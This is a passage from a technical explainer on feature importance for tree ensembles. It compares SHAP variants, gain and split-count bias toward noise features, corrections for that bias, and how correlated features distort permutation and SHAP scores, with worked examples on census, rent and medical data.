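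Combining trees with different roots does not always remove such differences. Liu and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on each of 96 datasets and measured the average size of the main effects and interactions, both with path-dependent weights and with their own algorithm, FastPD, which fills in unknown features from the full training data. In 33 datasets, the two methods' results differed by more than 30% for at least one of the leading effects. When FastPD used only 100 background people instead of the full data, its results changed that much in only 9 datasets.

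One example uses the "Adult" census data. FastPD estimates that the interaction between age and relationship slightly raises the predicted chance of a high income for husbands of prime working age, but has an effect near zero or slightly negative for wives of that age. With path-dependent weights, the estimated interaction is zero for both, which would suggest that age affects husbands and wives equally.

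The main argument for path-dependent values has been their speed, but faster interventional algorithms are weakening it. Liu and colleagues timed the algorithms on 20 trees and 8,000 people, using the same people as background data. The standard interventional algorithm took 295 seconds, FastPD about 1.3, and the path-dependent algorithm less than 0.1. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) introduces Woodelf, an algorithm that computes both variants. Its running time for the interventional variant grows with the number of people plus the number of background people, instead of their product. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) extends it to deep trees. Still, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes the path-dependent variant as the most widely used.

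### Credit for features that the model ignores

A third way to handle unknown features is to average the model's output over the people who match the person on every known feature. This conditional expectation accounts for dependence between features, and path-dependent TreeSHAP is meant to approximate it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that this approach can give credit to features the model never uses.

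In one of their examples, the model predicts y² and ignores x. Nearly all the data have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, so the average prediction is about 2.5. In one extremely rare case, x and y are both 5, and the prediction is 25. Either value alone identifies this case, so whichever feature is revealed first receives the whole difference of 22.5. Averaging over both orders gives x and y 11.25 each.

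The problem also arises with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Shapley values computed with conditional expectations were also nonzero for the other seven. Someone checking whether a lending model uses a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that it does.

Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that, despite this result, the Shapley axioms still hold for the expected outputs, including the axiom that a feature with no influence gets no credit. Revealing x changes the expected output, even though changing x would not change the prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace unknown features with values from one chosen baseline example, which always gives unused features zero credit. Averaging the resulting scores over many baselines gives the interventional values.

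The objection applies less to TreeSHAP than to exact conditional expectations, because both TreeSHAP variants give zero to a feature that no tree splits on. Crediting an unused feature can also be useful. If a lending model is not given ethnicity but uses postcodes that reveal it, conditional values for ethnicity would show the connection. Filom and colleagues describe interventional values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data, and say the choice depends on the application.

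Interventional values can fail in the opposite direction, by being zero for a feature that the model uses. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs an example with two features in which all the data lie on a ring. The model depends on both features, but the SHAP values of one are zero at every point on the ring. The model's outputs for combinations outside the ring, which never occur in the data, cancel that feature's contribution. Exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by chance, but the example shows that a mean absolute SHAP of zero does not prove that a feature is safe to remove.

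### What one number cannot say about an interaction

A SHAP value can be a poor guide to what would happen if a feature changed, even when the features are independent and all these ways of filling in values therefore agree. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues this using a model that multiplies its features, each of which averages zero.

If two such features have values of 10 and 0.1, their product is 1, and each gets a SHAP value of 0.5 because the expected product is zero until both are known. But raising the first feature by one unit changes the prediction by 0.1, whereas raising the second by the same amount changes it by 10. The equal SHAP values correctly divide the prediction, but they do not show how sensitive it is to either feature.

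The reason is that each SHAP value includes a share of the interaction, as it did for fever and cough. Liu and colleagues give the general form:

SHAP value = the feature's own effect + ½ of each two-way interaction + ⅓ of each three-way interaction + …

They recommend reporting these parts separately. SHAP interaction values do this for pairs of features, and here they would show that neither feature has an effect of its own. An analyst who saw this would have reason not to read either 0.5 as an effect, but would still have to change the inputs directly to find the 0.1 and the 10.

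### Models and causes

The effect of blood protein on the predicted risk of death, like the effect of a garden on rent, may not be causal. High blood protein could be a sign of an illness, in which case a treatment that lowered the protein would not remove the illness.

A second model in the paper by Lundberg and colleagues shows why this matters. They used data on 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease to predict who would progress to the final stage within four years. The SHAP values show the risk starting to rise at a systolic blood pressure of about 125. Yet they also cite SPRINT, a trial that randomly assigned patients to a target below 120 or below 140. The lower target reduced cardiovascular disease but made no difference to the progression of kidney disease. (Long-term follow-up of another study did suggest a benefit for the kidneys.)

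SHAP was designed to explain predictions, which is what a hospital needs when checking whether its model relies on a faulty measurement. Liu and colleagues distinguish this use from learning how features relate to outcomes, which requires further assumptions, such as independent features. Even a correct account of that relationship may not be causal. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes a variant that incorporates causal knowledge, which the analyst has to supply.

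### Recent alternatives

Some newer methods look for the features that predict each person's real outcome, instead of explaining the model's output. *Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a decision tree is equivalent to a linear regression. Each split becomes a variable with one value for examples that go left, another for those that go right, and zero for those that never reach it. A feature's MDI is then proportional to how well the variables from its splits explain the training outcomes.

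Local MDI+ adds the original feature to these variables, so that the regression can represent a straight line as well as steps. It then fits a new regression with a penalty on large coefficients, including the examples that each tree left out of its bootstrap sample. To score a feature for one person, it multiplies each of the feature's coefficients by that person's value for the corresponding variable, adds the products, and averages the totals over the trees.

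Liang and colleagues compared Local MDI+ with TreeSHAP and two other methods on 12 datasets. For each person, they kept only the features that a method ranked highest, replaced the rest with averages and trained a new forest. With 10% of the features kept, Local MDI+ had an average rank of 1.25 among the four methods, against 2.83 for TreeSHAP. Its rankings also changed less when they retrained the forest with different random seeds, and it still performed best on boosted models. It was usually slower than TreeSHAP.

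The comparison somewhat favours Local MDI+, because it fits its regression to the actual outcomes and features do better in the test if they predict those outcomes. TreeSHAP explains the original forest, including any mistakes it has learned. The tests also use only the order of the scores, so they do not show whether a score twice as large means twice the effect.

*Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models* (Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that is closer to the effect on the prediction. It is the average squared change in the output when random noise is added to a person's features, calculated exactly rather than by sampling. Rankings based on this measure matched or beat SHAP's in tests that randomised the top features, but SHAP did better in tests that involved retraining. The measure squares the changes, as gain does, and depends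 on how much noise the analyst adds.

*Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (Vuk, Ihlo and Behr, 2026) presents a method that lists the features behind one person's prediction and marks whether a high or a low value of each drives it, without estimating the size of any effect. The method looks for features that often appear together on the paths that person's data follow through the forest, ignoring splits with little gain. Vuk, Ihlo and Behr prove that, with enough data and under certain assumptions, it finds the right features and interactions when the outcome depends on combinations of thresholds, as in the fever and cough trees.

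## Noise features that look important

In the fever and cough trees, both features affected the outcome, but gain ranked them in the wrong order. Gain can also rank a feature that has no effect above one that matters. This happens mostly when some features have many more distinct values than others.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) showed in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* that noise features can look important. They simulated five predictors, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. The outcome was yes or no with equal probability, independent of all five predictors, so a sensible score should be similar for each. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with 120 examples per dataset. In a standard random forest, split count and gain were both much higher for the predictors with many categories. Gain was also higher for the continuous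 predictor, and was the more biased of the two scores.

In a second simulation, the two-category predictor did affect the outcome. At the strongest setting, the chance of a "yes" was 30% in one category and 70% in the other. Gain still failed to identify the predictor, whose average score was only slightly higher than when it had no effect.

Permutation importance did better, averaging about zero for useless predictors however many categories they had. But it varied most from run to run for the predictor with 20 categories, so that predictor could rank first by chance in a single run. Strobl and colleagues counted how often the informative predictor had the highest permutation importance.

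| Chance of "yes" in the two categories | Standard forest | Forest with unbiased splits |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

Picking one of the five at random would be right 20% of the time, so for the weakest effect the standard forest did no better than guessing. The last column comes from `cforest`, an R function that chooses the feature for each split with a statistical test that allows for the number of categories. It also predicted better, with an error rate of 34% at the strongest setting, compared with 40% for the standard forest and 30% for the best possible rule.

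### Why a useless split has a positive gain

Suppose a feature has nothing to do with the outcome, and the outcome has a variance of σ². In an infinite dataset, the two sides of a split would have the same mean, and D would be zero. In a finite one, D is a little above or below zero by chance, with a variance of σ²/(n·p(1−p)). Putting this into the gain formula gives

expected gain of one arbitrary split on noise = n·p(1−p) · σ²/(n·p(1−p)) = σ²

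The gain squares D, so chance differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2023) derive the equivalent result for boosted trees with squared error in *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance*. They also prove that the training gain of a split, before any penalties, is never negative. It is zero only if both sides would get the same leaf value, which is rare.

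The algorithm tries every possible cut on each feature and keeps the best one. There is one way to cut a feature with two categories and seven ways to cut a feature with four. For a single cut on noise, the chance that the gain exceeds 3.84σ² is about 5%. If seven cuts were independent, the chance that at least one exceeded it would be 30%. The real figure is lower because the cuts overlap. The algorithm then compares the features' best cuts, and a feature with more possible cuts has had more chances to fit the noise.

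The table shows how important noise features can look in the simulation by Strobl and colleagues. The last column is the expected total gain if a tree split on one feature alone until it had separated all of that feature's values.

| Predictor | Ways to split 120 examples | Expected total gain from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories | 1 | 1σ² |
| 4 categories | 7 | 3σ² |
| 10 categories | 511 | 9σ² |
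| 20 categories | 524,287 | 19σ² |
| Continuous | 119 | 119σ² |

A continuous predictor has fewer possible first splits than one with 20 categories, but a tree can keep splitting on it until each leaf holds one example, and so fit all the variation in the outcome.

Gain missed the informative predictor because the real part of that predictor's gain is barely larger than the gain noise can produce. With chances of 30% and 70%, D is 0.4, and the real part is 120 × 0.25 × 0.4², or 4.8. The outcome's variance is 0.25, so noise alone can give the predictor with 20 categories a gain of 19 × 0.25, or 4.75.

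Bootstrap sampling makes noise features look even more important, because drawing examples with replacement duplicates some and omits others, which adds to the chance differences already in the data. This roughly doubles the expected gain from one arbitrary split on a noise feature. Strobl and colleagues found that bootstrap sampling biased split counts even in `cforest`, and that drawing smaller samples without replacement removed the bias.

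### Why deep trees make it worse

The expected gain of an arbitrary split on noise is σ², whether the node has a thousand examples or ten. The gain from a real effect is proportional to the number of examples, so it shrinks further down the tree, where there are also many more splits.

Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, show the consequences in a deliberately hard test with 1,000 examples and ten features. Only one feature, a yes/no variable, affects the outcome. It changes the outcome by 1 unit, while the noise has a standard deviation of 5. At the root, the real effect contributes a gain of 1,000 × 0.25 × 1² = 250, compared with 25 from an arbitrary split on a noise feature. In a node with 20 examples, the real effect contributes only 5, while the noise split still contributes 25.

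The informative feature had an average rank of 3.7 by gain across 100 repetitions when the trees were three levels deep. When they were ten levels deep, its average rank was 10.0, so it came last every time. A three-level tree has at most seven splits, while a ten-level tree can have more than a thousand.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, put a limit on the damage. If noise features are independent of the relevant ones, their combined expected gain per example is at most

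C · d · log(n·f) / m

where d is the maximum depth, n the number of examples, f the number of features, m the smallest number of examples allowed in a leaf, and C a constant. Reducing the minimum leaf size from 50 to 5 raises the limit tenfold, even before counting the extra depth. In the extreme case, with only noise features and a fully grown tree, the features' gains add up to the entire variance of the outcome. Li and colleagues suggest growing shallow trees or counting only the upper splits of deep ones. By their reasoning, leaves of more than about √n examples, or 32 in a dataset of 1,000, should keep the noise gain very small.

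The problem is even worse for split counts, which weight all splits equally. Most splits in a deep tree are near the bottom, where features with many cut points are most likely to be chosen by chance.

### Boosted trees and SHAP

Boosting normally uses shallow trees, but it uses many, and later trees fit errors that contain more noise. Adler and Painsky (2022), in *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection*, repeated Strobl and colleagues' simulation using 6,000 examples, one continuous feature, and four features with 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories. They trained 100 trees of depth 3. When no feature mattered, the two with the most categories together received almost 90% of the gain in LightGBM and in a standard boosting implementation.

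In a second test, only the feature with 10 categories affected the outcome. The chance of a "yes" was 70% for half of its categories and 30% for the other half. An ideal score would give this feature 100% of the importance.

| Share credited to the informative feature | Standard boosting | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (for CatBoost, its default score) | 37% | 42% | 91% |
| Mean absolute SHAP | | 55% | 90% |
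| Permutation importance on test data | 95% | 95% | 99% |

SHAP values helped only a little in LightGBM. They divide up the model's predictions, including any noise the model has fitted, so a feature can have a large mean absolute SHAP value without making the model more accurate. CatBoost did better on every score because it fits less noise. It replaces each category with a number calculated from past outcomes, excluding the example's own outcome.

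Adler and Painsky also tested data on whether Amazon employees should get access to a resource. The resource's identifier has 7,518 categories in 32,769 records, and it received a high importance score in all three libraries. Yet LightGBM and standard boosting predicted better without it. Shuffling the identifier worsened predictions much more on the training data than on the test data, which was a warning sign.

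### The survey weight in the census model

The census model has a similar feature, the survey weight "fnlwgt", which ranges from about 12,000 to 1.5 million people per record in the training data. The weight may be loosely related to income because of how the survey sampled different groups, but there is no obvious reason for it to predict anyone's earnings. According to Zhou and Hooker, some analysts delete it before fitting a model.

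The survey weight ranks second by split count in YDF's model. Its 515 splits are 12% of all splits but account for only 1.9% of the total gain. They average a gain of 0.42, compared with 2.7 for the whole model. In the first tree, an arbitrary split on noise would have an expected gain of 0.18, and choosing the best of many cut points can easily more than double that. Most of the survey weight's gain could therefore be noise.

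One of its splits has no effect. It divides 260 high earners in the first tree into groups of 250 and 10, and both groups get the same output. The recorded gain is about 0.0000000000000001, presumably a rounding error, but it is above zero, and the split adds one to the count.

The survey weight's permutation score for accuracy on the test data is −0.0003, because shuffling it led to the three fewer errors mentioned earlier. Its scores in the other permutation lists are positive but small. Under AUC, for example, capital gain scores 48 times as high. The model may therefore get a little useful information from the survey weight, but far less than its split count suggests.

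The survey weight's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.093, more than twice that of race and slightly above that of native country. The weight therefore moves a prediction up or down by an average of 0.093 log-odds, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 52%. These changes barely improve the model's predictions.

The survey weight ranks much higher by gain in random forests, which have deeper trees, than in the boosted model, where it came eleventh. Zhou and Hooker trained a forest on 5,000 people from the same census data, with a column of random numbers added. The random column came third by gain, and the survey weight was also in the top three.

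### Measuring gain on held-out data

The bias arises because the algorithm uses the same data to choose a split and to measure its gain. Li and colleagues prove that a feature's gain in a tree equals the covariance between its Saabas contributions and the outcomes in that tree's training sample. Their corrected score, MDI-oob, uses the out-of-bag examples instead. It was often 5% to 10% better than other scores at separating relevant features from noise. Zhou and Hooker object that it reduces the bias but does not remove it.

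Zhou and Hooker also use out-of-bag examples, but they combine them with the training data. Let D be the difference between the two sides of a split in the training data and D′ the difference in the held-out data. If both datasets divide in the same proportions, then for squared error

training gain = n·p(1−p)·D²

held-out gain = n·p(1−p)·(2·D·D′ − D²)

For a noise feature, D′ averages zero, so the held-out gain averages −n·p(1−p)·D². Using it alone would overcorrect, because predicting from chance differences makes new predictions worse. Zhou and Hooker therefore add the two gains, which leaves

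corrected gain = 2·n·p(1−p)·D·D′

This averages zero for noise, because D′ is equally likely to point in the same direction as D or the opposite one. For classification, multiplying training proportions by held-out proportions in the Gini index gives the same expression.

In the hard test with ten features, the correction moved the informative feature from last place to an average rank of 1.6 in regression and 1.7 in classification, even with trees ten levels deep. In another simulation, with 1,000 examples and five features, ordinary gain ranked the informative feature first in regression only when its effect exceeded 0.6 standard deviations of the noise, while corrected gain ranked it first at 0.1, the smallest effect tested. On the census data, the random column scored close to zero and the survey weight came last.

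The correction centers the scores of noise features on zero, which also fixes much of the ranking. Individual scores still vary around zero, and they vary more for features with many possible splits, so a small positive score for such a feature may be due to chance.

*The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents a different correction for random forests that is almost as fast to compute as ordinary gain. Like earlier methods, it estimates the bias from artificial features that have the same structure as the real ones but no link to the outcome. In the ten-feature test, it gave the informative feature an average rank between 1.5 and 2.5.

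### Unbiased gain for boosted trees

Boosting libraries calculate gain from slopes and curvatures, so the correction for squared error does not carry over directly. In the earlier formula, each side of a split contributes G²/H, ignoring penalties, where G is the sum of the slopes and H the sum of the curvatures. Zhang and colleagues replace this with

G · G′/H′

where G comes from the training data and G′ and H′ come from separate validation data. As in the method of Zhou and Hooker, a product of two independent estimates takes the place of a square.

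The average of a ratio such as G′/H′ depends on how many examples go into it, so the terms for a noise feature would not cancel if the two sides had different numbers of validation examples. Zhang and colleagues therefore draw equally large random samples of validation examples from the left side, the right side and the whole node. For a noise feature, G′/H′ then has the same average in all three samples. Since G for the left and right sides adds up to G for the node, the expected gain is exactly zero.

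One simulation compared ordinary gain with unbiased gain on one informative feature and two uninformative ones. The outcome was 0.1 times the informative feature, a yes/no variable, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The uninformative features were a six-category variable and a continuous one. Over 1,000 repetitions, ordinary gain typically ranked both uninformative features above the informative one. Unbiased gain ranked the informative feature first, and the other two had average scores of zero.

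On 14 real datasets with more than 30 features each, Zhang and colleagues trained new models on only the top 10%, 20% or 30% of features. Features chosen by unbiased gain gave better predictions on average than those chosen by ordinary gain, permutation importance or SHAP. Like the tests of Local MDI+, this comparison is evidence that the scores rank features well, but not that they measure the size of each feature's effect.

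### Adding noise to the categories

In *Just Add Noise* (September 2026), Li and Melikechi propose a simpler remedy that changes neither the algorithm nor the score. They code each category as a whole number and add a random number between −0.0001 and 0.0001 to it. A yes/no feature then has as many distinct values as a continuous one. The categories remain far apart, so a tree can still separate them, and prediction errors on 51 datasets hardly changed.

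Li and Melikechi first prove where the noise in the outcome goes. Suppose the outcome is the sum of a continuous feature's effect, a yes/no feature's effect and random noise, all independent. Under certain conditions, as the dataset grows, the gains per example in fully grown trees approach

gain of the yes/no feature → variance of its effect

gain of the continuous feature → variance of its effect + variance of the noise

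A tree can split on the yes/no feature only once along each path, and after that only the continuous feature can fit the noise. In one example, the two features' effects and the noise each have a variance of 1, so the continuous feature gets two thirds of the gain and the yes/no feature gets one third. If noise is added to the yes/no feature, each gets half.

The main simulation had 200 examples, 25 continuous features and 25 yes/no features. Five features of each kind affected the outcome. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen relevant feature outscored a randomly chosen irrelevant one when the effects were linear. In the last column, each yes/no feature was correlated with a continuous one.

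| Score | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, ordinary gain | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Random forest, noise added | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Held-out correction of Zhou and Hooker | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| XGBoost, ordinary gain | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| XGBoost, noise added | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Adding noise greatly improved the rankings from random forests but made little difference for XGBoost. Li and Melikechi also tried it on 306 patients with bladder cancer, predicting survival from 425 features. Cancer stage, an established predictor with three levels in these data, had a median rank of 36 by ordinary gain in a random forest, and adding noise moved it to first.

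This method corrects the ranking, but useless features still score above zero. It gives every feature a similar chance to fit noise, which spreads the gain from noise more evenly among useless features but doesn't remove it. Li and Melikechi prove that if all features are continuous, interchangeable and useless, each has the same expected share of the importance. With ten such features, each would average 10%.

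Sharing the noise also distorts the scale. Suppose a yes/no feature's effect has a variance of 9, a continuous feature's effect has a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 4. Ordinary gain would approach 9 for the yes/no feature and 5 for the continuous one, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. If the two features shared the noise equally after the correction, the gains would be 11 and 3, or 3.7 to 1. Neither ratio matches that of the effects' variances, 9 to 1, or that of their typical sizes, 3 to 1.

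### Why corrected gain is still not an effect size

Even a perfect correction would leave the scale of gain unchanged. For a real effect in a large dataset, the held-out difference D′ is close to the training difference D, so 2·n·p(1−p)·D·D′ becomes 2·n·p(1−p)·D². The effect is still squared and multiplied by the number of examples and by how evenly the feature divides them. Li and Melikechi's theorem likewise shows that, without the noise, a feature's gain is the variance of its effect, which for a yes/no feature is p(1−p)·D².

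The rent tree has no noise to remove. If the held-out flats had the same rents, the corrected gains would be twice the original figures, at 400,000 for size and 324,000 for the garden, so the garden would still rank second.

Taking the square root would undo only the squaring, and noise features now often have negative totals, which have no real square root. Setting the negative totals to zero, as some SAS procedures do, would make the noise features average slightly above zero again.

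## Two features that carry the same information

Correcting for noise does not determine how to divide the credit between two predictive features that duplicate each other. Suppose the list of twenty flats also gives the number of rooms, and every small flat has two rooms and every large flat has three. Splitting on size or on rooms then divides the flats in the same way, so the two features are interchangeable in a tree.

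### Masking

In real data, one feature is rarely an exact copy of another. Suppose there are 2,000 flats in the same proportions as the original twenty, except that one small flat without a garden has three rooms. At the root, a split on size would give a gain of 20.00 million and a split on rooms 19.95 million. The tree splits on size, then on the garden, and predicts every rent exactly. It never splits on rooms, so the total gain for rooms is zero, even though its gain at the root would have been only a quarter of a percent lower than that for size. If the rents had followed the number of rooms and the odd entry had been in the size column, the tree would have split on rooms instead, and the total gain for size would have been zero.

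Statisticians call this masking. *Classification and Regression Trees* (Breiman et al., 1984) addresses it with surrogate splits. At each node, the algorithm finds, for each of the other features, the split that divides the examples most nearly as the chosen split does. The tree can then use these surrogates to place examples that are missing a value for the chosen feature. The book's importance score also includes the reduction in error that each feature's surrogate would have achieved. Rooms would then score about 19.95 million for the root, almost as much as size. But this counts the same reduction in error twice, so the scores no longer add up to the total.

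Friedman's score for boosted trees and the scores in XGBoost, LightGBM and scikit-learn count only the splits that the trees contain, so masking can affect all of them.

### Boosting and forests

Adding more trees does not necessarily help. Suppose a boosted model with one-split trees learns y = 3·x₁, and a near copy, x₂, agrees with x₁ on 99% of examples. A split on x₂ then has 96% of the gain of a split on x₁. In the earlier two-feature example, the model began to use the weaker feature at the 12th tree because that feature had an effect of its own that the model had not yet learned. Here x₂ has no effect of its own, and its gain shrinks in step with that of x₁. The gain from x₁ is therefore always larger, and after 100 trees the model has split on x₁ 100 times and never on x₂.

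When two features are exact copies, splitting on either one gives the same gain, and how the importance is divided between them depends on the software. In *Why does sklearn tree model "split" feature importance within identical features?*, a scikit-learn discussion on GitHub, a user reports that XGBoost gives all the importance to one of the identical features, whereas scikit-learn's trees spread it among them. Someone suggests in reply that scikit-learn chooses arbitrarily between splits with the same gain.

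Column sampling, an option in boosting libraries, hides a random subset of the features from each tree, so trees can use x₂, the losing copy, when x₁ is hidden. If each tree can use five features out of ten, x₁ is available to 50% of the trees, and x₂ is available without x₁ to another 28%. x₂ therefore appears in about 36% of the trees that use either one. The gains can be split more unevenly than the trees, because at a learning rate of 0.1 the first of these trees accounts for 19% of the pair's total gain.

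Random forests usually divide the importance more evenly between the two copies, because they draw a new subset of features at every split. With 30 features and five drawn at each split, the two copies are rarely available together. If they are the strongest predictors at the root and one is always chosen when both are available, the other is still used in about 46% of the root splits that use either copy.

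### Half the effect each

The simplest forest that gives size and rooms equal importance has two trees for the twenty flats. One tree splits first on size and the other on rooms, and both then split on the garden. The forest averages the two trees, so a large flat's size adds 100 euros to its prediction and its third room adds another 100. The predictions are all the same as those of a forest whose two trees both use size.

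| Score | Size, without the copy | Size and rooms, each | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the prediction | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Split count, both trees | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total gain, average per tree | 200,000 | 100,000 | 162,000 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, interventional | 100 | 50 | 54 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 20,000 | 5,000 | 16,200 |

The copy halves most of the scores for size but cuts its permutation importance to a quarter. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show why with a formula for linear models fitted by least squares. A feature's permutation importance per example is

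permutation importance = 2·b²·(variance of the feature)

where b is the feature's coefficient. The formula holds however strongly the features are correlated, and halving b divides the result by four.

The permutation importances of size and rooms add up to only 10,000, half of what size had alone. The other half appears only when both columns change at once. If an analyst shuffles them as a block, so that each flat gets both values from the same other flat, the error rises by the full 20,000. With k equal copies, each has 1/k of the original SHAP score and 1/k² of the original permutation importance, so each of ten copies would have 1% of the original permutation importance.

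The garden, which ranked below size on gain, SHAP and permutation importance, now ranks first on all three. The new order happens to match the effects of 300 and 200 euros, but it changed because someone added a column, and the scores are no better at measuring effects than before.

Even the effect of size on the prediction is now ambiguous. Raising size while holding rooms fixed adds 100 euros, but the data contain no large flats with two rooms. A model that added 300 euros for size and subtracted 100 for the third room would fit the data just as well, and its permutation importance for size would be 45,000. Only the joint effect of 200 euros is the same in every model that fits the data.

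As in the diabetes model, SHAP values based on exact conditional expectations can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. If no tree split on rooms, they would still give rooms half the credit for size. *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees* (Sun, 2022) describes this as credit creeping between correlated features.

### An accurate forest with no important features

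The scikit-learn example *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* trains a random forest to tell malignant from benign breast tumours using 30 measurements. Many of these are near copies of one another, such as each tumour's radius, perimeter and area. The forest classifies 97% of the test cases correctly, yet shuffling any single feature lowers its accuracy on the training data by at most 0.012, or about five of the 426 tumours. On the test data, the changes look like random variation.

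An accurate model can rely on these measurements even though each has a low score, because when one measurement changes, the trees that use the others still vote for the right answer. Using accuracy to measure importance makes the scores even smaller, because accuracy changes only when enough trees change their votes to reverse the forest's decision.

The tutorial's remedy is to group the features by their rank correlations, choose a cut-off by eye, and keep one feature from each group. A new forest trained on the selected features is again 97% accurate, and its permutation scores are no longer all close to zero. However, each score now describes a group of features, not just the one kept. The tutorial's code keeps whichever feature comes first in each group, so the feature named on the chart depends partly on column order. Shuffling each group as a block would avoid deleting columns but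 still require a cut-off.

### Shuffling into empty regions

Correlation can also push permutation importance up. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, simulated an outcome with known coefficients:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5·x₇ + 0.8·x₈ + 1.2·x₉ + 1.5·x₁₀ + noise

Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. In one version all the features were independent, and in the other x₁ and x₂ had a correlation parameter of 0.9. Hooker and colleagues trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 examples, repeated the simulation 50 times, and averaged each feature's rank.

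All three kinds of model ranked the features by their coefficients when the features were independent. When x₁ and x₂ were correlated, the linear models still did so, but the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked the pair above x₉ as well, although its coefficient is 20% larger.

More data reduced the error but did not remove it. In a variant, x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8, so their average rank should have been fourth from the bottom. At high correlations, their average rank fell as the datasets grew from 100 to 5,000 examples, but never below fifth from the bottom.

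This happens because shuffling creates examples unlike any in the training data. In a model that includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column marks men as pregnant about as often as women. The model was not trained on any pregnant men, so the importance score depends on how it extrapolates to them.

Hooker and colleagues show how this happens in a forest with a simpler outcome, y = x₁ plus noise, and a correlated feature, x₂, that has no effect. In nearly all the training examples, x₁ and x₂ have similar values. Suppose an example has a value of 0.1 for both, and shuffling changes x₂ to 0.9. No training examples are near this new point, so any leaf that covers it must base its prediction on examples farther away. Some of these leaves contain examples where both features are low and predict about 0.1, while others contain examples where both are high and predict about 0.9. The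 forest's average is therefore well above 0.1, and x₂ appears important although changing it should do nothing.

This only partly explains why both features rise in importance when both have real effects. Hooker and colleagues add that the pair's combined signal is stronger when the features move together, so the trees split on at least one of them more often.

The results do not contradict the breast cancer example. Near copies that substitute for one another lower each other's scores, while predictions in regions without data raise them. Which influence is stronger depends on the model and the data, so an analyst cannot correct permutation scores by always adjusting them in one direction.

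### Conditional permutation

One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among examples with similar values of the other features. A 2008 version for random forests shuffles values only among examples that fall on the same side of all the tree's cut points for the other features. If the tree has a cut point between two and three rooms, a three-room flat could receive the size of another three-room flat, but not that of a two-room flat.

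In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (April 2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues reran the ten-feature test with a different way of shuffling. They transform each feature to follow a normal distribution, predict it from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back to the original scale. They prove that the new examples follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between features has a form called a Gaussian copula, as it does in this test.

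Conditional permutation changes what the score measures. Using the true function instead of a trained model, Borgonovo and colleagues found that the importance of x₁ is 0.1667 when the features are independent. When x₁ and x₂ are correlated, the conditional importance of x₁ is only 0.0332, because x₂ already supplies most of the information. That is below the 0.0438 of x₇, which has half the coefficient. Ordinary shuffling in the trained forest instead raised the scores of x₁ and x₂. Conditional permutation came close to the true conditional values for the linear model and the neural network, but was less reliable for the forest.

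The other test, on Boston house prices, suggests that trees suffer less from extrapolation than some other models. In a linear regression with interactions, ordinary permutation importance for the share of land zoned for large plots was about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. Restricted shuffling reduced it to 0.72. The regression's SHAP values were also unreliable. A house worth $8,800 got a SHAP value of $448,000 for its tax rate, because the calculation included predictions as low as minus $1 million. The random forest's permutation scores changed much less under restricted shuffling. The forest's predictions are averages of prices in the training data, so they cannot fall outside the range of those prices.

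Conditional permutation requires a model of how each feature depends on all the others. That relationship is known in a simulation, but it can rarely be determined exactly from real data, and a poor estimate brings back some of the unrealistic examples.

### Retraining without a feature

Another remedy is to delete a feature, train a new model and measure how much worse it predicts. This never requires a prediction for an unrealistic example. For a linear model,

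increase in squared error = b²·(variance of the feature that the others cannot predict)

Conditional permutation gives twice this amount. Dividing by the unpredictable variance would recover b², but Hooker and colleagues note that this is exact only for linear models.

For the twenty flats, deleting the garden raises the mean squared error by 8,100. Deleting only size or only rooms raises it by zero, because the new trees use the other feature instead. Deleting both raises it by 10,000. An analyst who removes every feature with a score of zero at once would therefore lose the best predictor. Removing features one at a time and recalculating the scores after each removal avoids this mistake.

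Retraining requires fitting one additional model per feature, or 79 for the mortality data. The results also reflect the training procedure more than the model already in use, so they cannot show whether that model relies on a particular column.

The scoring method can change which features an analyst keeps. Hooker and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features with a random forest. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values in the existing forest, but low when they shuffled them and trained a new one. Someone choosing features by the usual score, without retraining, might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have made later predictions worse.

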